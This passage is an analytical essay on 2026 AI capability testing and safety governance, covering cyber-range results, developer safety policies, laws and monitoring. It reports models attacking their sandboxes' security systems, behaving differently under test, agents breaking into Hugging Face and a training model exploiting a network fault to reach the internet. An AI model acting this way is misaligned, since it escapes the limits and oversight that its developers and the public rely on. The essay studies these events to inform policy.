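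AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all twelve attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The five hours cited in headlines was the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

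The test was easier than AISI had intended. A fault in a router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer computers. An important Windows protection was off, and automatic defences were running but nobody was there to respond to an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre as saying the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, so the result is more worrying for ordinary companies than for those with a good security team.

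AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). When one model always fails a test and the next always passes, testers know that ability has risen, but not how far it now exceeds the test. To find out, they need a harder test, which may take another five months. To have it ready in time, they must guess what models will be able to do by then. Testing therefore shortens the period that people have to forecast, but doesn't remove the need to forecast.

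### When a model recognises a test

Models may also recognise that they are being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra seemed to do. In April 2026 AISI described running an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows that an agent can work out a lot about where it is, but not that it will act differently as a result.

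A puzzle can still be a fair measure of a model's ability when the model recognises it as a test. The score would mislead only if the model held back. AISI has studied ways of detecting when models hold back, and in December 2025 it reported an exercise that compared ten of them.

Behavioural tests are more vulnerable, because a model that detects that it is being watched may follow the rules for that reason. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Later that month, AISI reported that in its own simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

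The two sets of tests differed in many ways, so the results don't establish that Astra recognised OpenAI's tests. It may instead have learned to avoid one kind of misconduct but not the other. Either way, its perfect score on the developer's test did not predict how it would behave in someone else's.

### Tools and effort

The amount of computing a tester allows can change the result as much as a new model does. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to twelve models on seven benchmarks. They let the models use far more tokens than usual, summarise earlier work so that they could keep going, and submit many answers.

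On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. The gain was similar on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many subjects. But on benchmarks of medical conversations and software repairs, a higher limit added only about 0.3 points. On AISI's capture-the-flag puzzles, all ten models McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

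Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder problems and solved them more reliably. Testing at a fixed budget can therefore understate the ability of each new generation by more than the last. A government that always tested with the same small budget might think progress was slowing when it wasn't.

Test scores also depend on whether the model is told when it is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when it was not. Giving a model this feedback is realistic in a test of hacking, because someone attacking a computer usually knows whether he has got in. It is less realistic in a test of biology questions, because a novice usually has no one to mark the answer.

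McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of success against spending rather than a single score. The low end of the curve suggests what an amateur could do with the model, and the high end what a wealthy state could do. If the curve is still rising when the testers run out of money, they know only that the model can do more than they saw. McFadyen and colleagues also kept their methods simple, so a determined user with better tools might do better at every level of spending.

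### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI had to make a decision on evidence of this kind in August 2026. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can do either of two things. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

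On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level, based on a few days of preliminary test results and expert opinion. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

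Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark that tests whether a model can write attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen material about these flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In tests run by experts, it also found ways to take over a computer through a hardened browser and to gain full control of a hardened operating system.

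*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, is a little more reserved. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

Both accounts can be right, since OpenAI's experts used different targets and "hardened" is a matter of degree. Irregular's difficulty levels are also only predictions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 per cent of the challenges Irregular labelled hard and 14 per cent of the easy ones, so the labels are not a good guide to which challenges a model can solve. But the definition of Critical refers to "many" systems, and a few striking successes do not obviously meet it, so OpenAI had to judge whether they were enough.

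The Zero Energy results in December gave the decision some support. Given only a general goal and no planted route, GPT-6 Astra had broken into a hardened network, which is close to the second way of reaching Critical. The network was simulated and had the weaknesses described above, so the results were not conclusive either. By then Astra had been in use for about three months, though the public version had safeguards that AISI's test version lacked.

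OpenAI was right to act before it was sure. Waiting for certainty would have let people keep using a Critical model under weaker controls for most of August, while acting early risked a few weeks' work if Astra turned out to be less capable.

"Cannot rule out" is a hard standard to apply, however, because no number of failed tests can completely rule out an ability. A company that took the phrase literally would have to treat every model as dangerous, and one that took it loosely could dismiss almost any warning. OpenAI did not say how likely it thought Astra was to be Critical. A stated probability would have let outsiders ask whether the company was consistent from one model to the next.

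### When the test does the harm

In 2026, capability tests led AI agents to gain unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn what machines can do before deciding how to control them. McCarthy and others who were willing to wait assumed that studying a machine was safe and that the danger would come when people used it.

The conditions that make a test informative can also make it dangerous. To learn what a capable attacker could do with a model, testers may switch off its safeguards and connect it to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the institute had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. AISI has since decided that testers must justify internet access each time, and it is introducing monitoring that can stop an agent during a test.

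Such controls can make a model's failure less informative. A model without internet access may fail because it cannot download a tool that a real attacker would have. AISI hopes to avoid this by controlling connections individually instead of cutting them all.

Giving up testing would not make anyone safer, since companies would still build the models and people would discover their abilities by using them. But testers have to choose the precautions for a model's first test before they know what it can do. The obvious approach is to start from what the previous model could do and allow for some improvement. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, so the allowance would have had to cover that difference.

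## How rules have been tied to capability findings

Discovering that a model is dangerous protects people only if somebody has to act on it. Since 2023 several AI companies have promised in advance how they will respond. The usual promise is an if-then commitment, under which a developer whose model has a certain capability must have certain safeguards in place, and if necessary will delay the model until it does (Karnofsky 2024). In a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign policy institute, Karnofsky presented these commitments as a way to prepare for serious risks without slowing new technology unnecessarily.

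The idea is in effect a compromise between Good and McCarthy, though Karnofsky may not have had either in mind. People settle the rule before the capability exists, as Good wanted, but take the expensive step only when evidence arrives, as McCarthy wanted. The rule also specifies what would end the wait, which McCarthy never did. People should also find it easier to agree on a rule before it threatens anyone's product than when a finished model is ready for sale.

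### The parts of a commitment

A company might promise not to release a model that can help a chemistry student make nerve gas until it can block such requests. It then has to say how much help counts (the threshold), how it will find out (the test), how reliable the blocking must be (the safeguard), who decides, and what happens if the blocking isn't ready. If it leaves out any of these, it can keep its promise as written without protecting anyone.

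A company that starts to build a safeguard only when a model crosses the threshold will be months late, so Anthropic's first policy was designed to give early warning. The company would test again whenever a model's effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in efficiency, had grown fourfold. The tests were to leave a sixfold buffer, so a model that passed would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The next tests would therefore come before the model could cross the threshold, provided that its abilities grew smoothly.

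The buffer was hard to establish in practice. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed number with informal estimates of how much further a model might improve.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

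Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains a threshold for something close to Good's intelligence explosion. A model reaches it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model also reaches it if there is "dramatic acceleration", which means that AI as a whole is progressing at double the normal rate, automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and progress seems likely to speed up further.

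In Anthropic's example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would mean two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. The normal rate is the fastest Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, or the rate it would otherwise expect, if that is higher.

In July 2026 Anthropic added that AI could be greatly speeding up research without meeting this second condition, if other causes slowed it by as much. Its reason is that a steady trend may continue. This is sensible if the purpose is to detect an explosion, but it means a company could depend heavily on machines for its research while progress looked normal. The first condition would be met only once the machines could do everything.

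In a Risk Report published every three to six months, Anthropic's staff assess the evidence on whether a model has crossed the threshold. There is no fixed test, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They need approval from the board and a trust of outsiders only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. If a report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out important information, an outside expert must review the full text and publish an opinion, but cannot stop the model.

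Anthropic separates the safeguards it plans to adopt from those it thinks the whole industry needs. It plans to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. For the industry, it recommends that each developer make a strong argument that its model has no dangerous goals and that no outsider, even a leading state, and no insider, "up to and including" the chief executive, could misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard on its own.

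It has promised to delay a model that passes the threshold in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue that the risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it can match them. In any other situation, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

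### Promises made in 2023 and rewritten later

In its earlier policy, of September 2023, Anthropic made a simpler promise, which was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, groups of safeguards for increasingly capable models. It described the second and third levels in detail and left the fourth and later ones largely undefined, because nobody knew what those models would be like. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar policies, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts eleven companies that have followed Anthropic.

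Anthropic kept its promise when the burden was moderate. In May 2025 it introduced its third level of safeguards for some models, including programs that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It did this although it was unsure whether the models had crossed the threshold. The lapses it had reported the year before were small, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving some basic elicitation techniques out of others.

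In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise. The first of three reasons it gave in the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), was that capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but such tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a laboratory trial to learn more, but newer models appeared before the trial finished.

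Its second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped governments would respond when models crossed a threshold, but governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. The third reason was that no company could meet the highest levels alone. RAND had found security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and thought that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

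Anthropic also argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI thinks it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about such constraints than to keep a commitment it would not follow. Both points are reasonable, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and a promise made amid competition is useful because it holds under pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it changed the promise before the promise was tested.

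OpenAI also revised its policy in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under the revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it could release a model with high capability if the safeguards were good enough. This is not obviously weaker, since the old limit had applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The Decoder reports that OpenAI could also adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall level of risk did not rise.

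In 2026, safety experts said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "High" level for cyber capability, without safeguards against misalignment that this framework required. OpenAI answered that it needed them only if the cyber risk arose "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown (Fortune, 2026). Whether or not OpenAI was right, it was interpreting its own promise, and no outside body could overrule it.

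### The pauses of 2026

Some costly precautions followed, but mostly in response to events that no threshold had covered. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its leading models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Later, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it was preparing for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold. It said the new security requirements had brought great cost and delay.

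On 20 September a model in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's wider use of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the next step.

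The precautions on GPT-6 Astra in August come closest to an if-then commitment that worked, because OpenAI had defined the Critical level in advance and acted before it was sure. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that even then the company was already rewriting the framework, this time to cover dangers during training more fully.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had put off pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. The pause did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and security for the files that contain the model. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a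 few months apart.

If Amodei is right about the race, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, so the first of its two promises to delay may never apply. The second depends on strong evidence about the safety of every relevant competitor, which is also hard to get. Amodei presents the six weeks as the company's own choice, and nothing in his account suggests that its policy required them.

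techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. But the post also notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, in the documents for its sale of shares. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real. Outsiders still can't judge how much it cost, or whether the company was ready to train in November.

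To their credit, both companies accepted delays despite close competition. But they made that choice at the time, on terms they set themselves, so a rival deciding whether to slow down or a government deciding whether to legislate cannot rely on them to do it again.

### How much evidence a rule needs

The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy" is mainly about whether governments should act before the evidence is clear. In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, called this problem the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared when the harm comes. As one way to reduce the dilemma, the report mentions rules that take effect when new evidence appears. The dilemma is close to Collingridge's, except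 that Collingridge worried more about whether people could still change the technology once they had the evidence.

One side wants governments to have strong evidence before they adopt strong rules. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the dangers of advanced models, and wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should leave the existing rules alone until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Also in 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that if policymakers chose "highly committal" policies, the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

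The best argument for this view is again that early rules may target the wrong technology. A marginal comparison also helps avoid attributing existing risks to a model. For example, if a criminal can already find a recipe for poison in a library, a model that repeats the recipe adds little risk.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the demand for evidence can prevent people from getting it. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons to keep it private. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft corrected the fault but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers advise companies not to write dangers down because an opponent may use the document in court, so a company that studies its risks honestly can be worse off than one that doesn't study them.

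Evidence can also be reassuring right up until a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Harms that are hard to measure in a laboratory, such as subtle prejudice in a model's choice of words, also get less study than those that are easy to measure.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce knowledge. They list fifteen process rules, including the registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February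 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen, and the United States and Britain one each.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare calls for evidence on AI with the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies. They print statements from the three debates side by side, and the wording is similar. But the United States Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco witness who asked for more evidence in 1965 was resisting a good deal of existing evidence. People who disagree about AI often have very little evidence. Casper and colleagues also found that the 2024 article did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. Those five should have disclosed them, but the article's argument could still be sound.

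Casper and colleagues call the possible harm of registration "practically negligible", since at worst a few companies would fill in unnecessary forms. That is plausible for registration, but independent risk assessments cost more, and the tests themselves can do harm. Some companies also fear that process rules will lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if people concluded from the information that stricter rules were necessary, and that evidence-based policy is supposed to allow this.

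The two sides have since moved closer. Bommasani and nineteen co-authors, among them Arvind Narayanan, argued in *Science* in July 2025 that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers. Most of these proposals would fit into the list by Casper and colleagues.

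Rules tied to capability tests still have to specify who bears the burden of proof when the tests are inconclusive. Anthropic's biology results proved neither danger nor safety, so they would have triggered a rule that applies until someone proves safety, but not one that applies only after someone proves danger. Anthropic held its own models to the stricter rule, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

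### What the laws require

The laws passed so far mostly require companies to produce and share knowledge. Whether they apply depends on the size of the model or company, not on whether anyone has found a dangerous capability.

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model counts as a possible systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than ten times that amount and places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as finally amended, is similar to SB 53.

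| Law | What developers must provide, and when | Power to act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the size limit; tests, risk assessments and reports of serious incidents | The Commission can demand access to a model, order its withdrawal and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026 |
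| SB 53 | A published safety framework; a report with each new model; notice of serious incidents within 15 days | The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, but notice of incidents within 72 hours | The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

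The European Commission has much more power than California or New York. It could fine a company with a turnover of $20 billion $600 million and take its model off the market. The California and New York laws let the states fine a company for hiding a danger or breaking its published promises, but not stop a release because a model is dangerous. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but removed the ban from the final version.

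SB 53 turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a framework stating the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So the law would not have prevented Anthropic's rewrite, which came with a long public explanation.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the documents they write to show legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements. It said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. This may leave the most demanding commitments unenforceable.

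California's law covers secret systems better. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Kokotajlo, Narayanan and Kapoor all wanted governments to watch for rapid progress inside companies, and these summaries give one government some information about it. But the companies write the summaries themselves, and the law gives officials no power to halt the work if a summary alarms them.

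### The accord and the calls to slow down

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but an auditor could still be useful if the companies provide real access and the auditor is allowed to publish its findings.

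Some of those who signed wanted more. Amodei had called that month for companies to slow, or "pace", the development of the most advanced AI, and his essay of 30 November was the second part of that argument. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that advances the field, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

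This rule addresses the intelligence explosion that Good described by forcing a pause in which people could study each new generation of machines before it helped to build the next. Nobody would have to prove that a model was dangerous, so the rule would avoid the problem of ambiguous thresholds. However, 90 days may be too short to gather evidence such as the results of a laboratory trial, and a company in another country could ignore the rule.

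thezvi, a critic of Amodei, doubts that such measures go far enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that by racing to build the most capable AI while setting an example of good practice, Anthropic encourages others to race, and that it could set the same example from second place. He also reports that Amodei regards his principles for legislation as a minimum and opposes a broad federal law that would override the states.

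OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) describes a plan in which developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. This is an if-then commitment for the whole industry, so a careful company would not fall behind its competitors by keeping it. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that people could monitor the system's behaviour well enough.

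OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity (how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text), combined with other tests. A model with low perplexity has learned a lot about language and the world. But perplexity depends on the text used, and it does not measure specific dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a bank, so developers would still need to test for those. Someone would also have to decide whether a safeguard was sufficient, and OpenAI and its rivals have obvious reasons not to let one another make that decision.

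### The proposals of the 1970s and their counterparts

Michie's auditing procedures now have several counterparts, including the outside reviews in Anthropic's policy and the external auditor in the White House accord. Most of these auditors examine a company's tests and conduct. Michie wanted to audit the programs themselves, and AISI's work is closer to that.

OpenAI's monitoring of its models resembles his "program-understanding programs". Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 that a serious alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it covers. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon,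 including defence against other models. This is close to McCarthy's hope of asking the machine for help and carries the same risk.

AISI and the panel that writes the International AI Safety Report are counterparts to Good's association and the review board that Firschein and colleagues wanted. Neither has all the duties planned for the board, which included recommending laws and setting standards. Public education has advanced least. Michie had hoped for programs that would teach users how a system worked. Companies now publish long reports on their models, but few users could follow them.

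The EU AI Act partly matches Weizenbaum's belief that some tasks are wrong for a machine, however able it is. The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. It treats the use of AI in courts as high-risk rather than banning it, and its preamble states that the final decision must remain with a human. The duties for high-risk systems of this kind begin in December 2027. Good's proposal that the United Nations should control a single ultraintelligent machine has no counterpart in these laws or policies.

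None of this shows that the earlier writers influenced the later ones. The closest connection is Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, which host copies of some of the old texts. He could easily have read them, but that does not show he took the if-then commitment from them.

In 2023, Anthropic said it had modeled its AI Safety Levels on the American biosafety levels, which set stricter laboratory rules for more dangerous organisms. Those levels drew a good deal from the rules that scientists and public agencies wrote for recombinant DNA in the 1970s. The best-documented influence of that decade on rules tied to AI capabilities therefore comes from its biologists.
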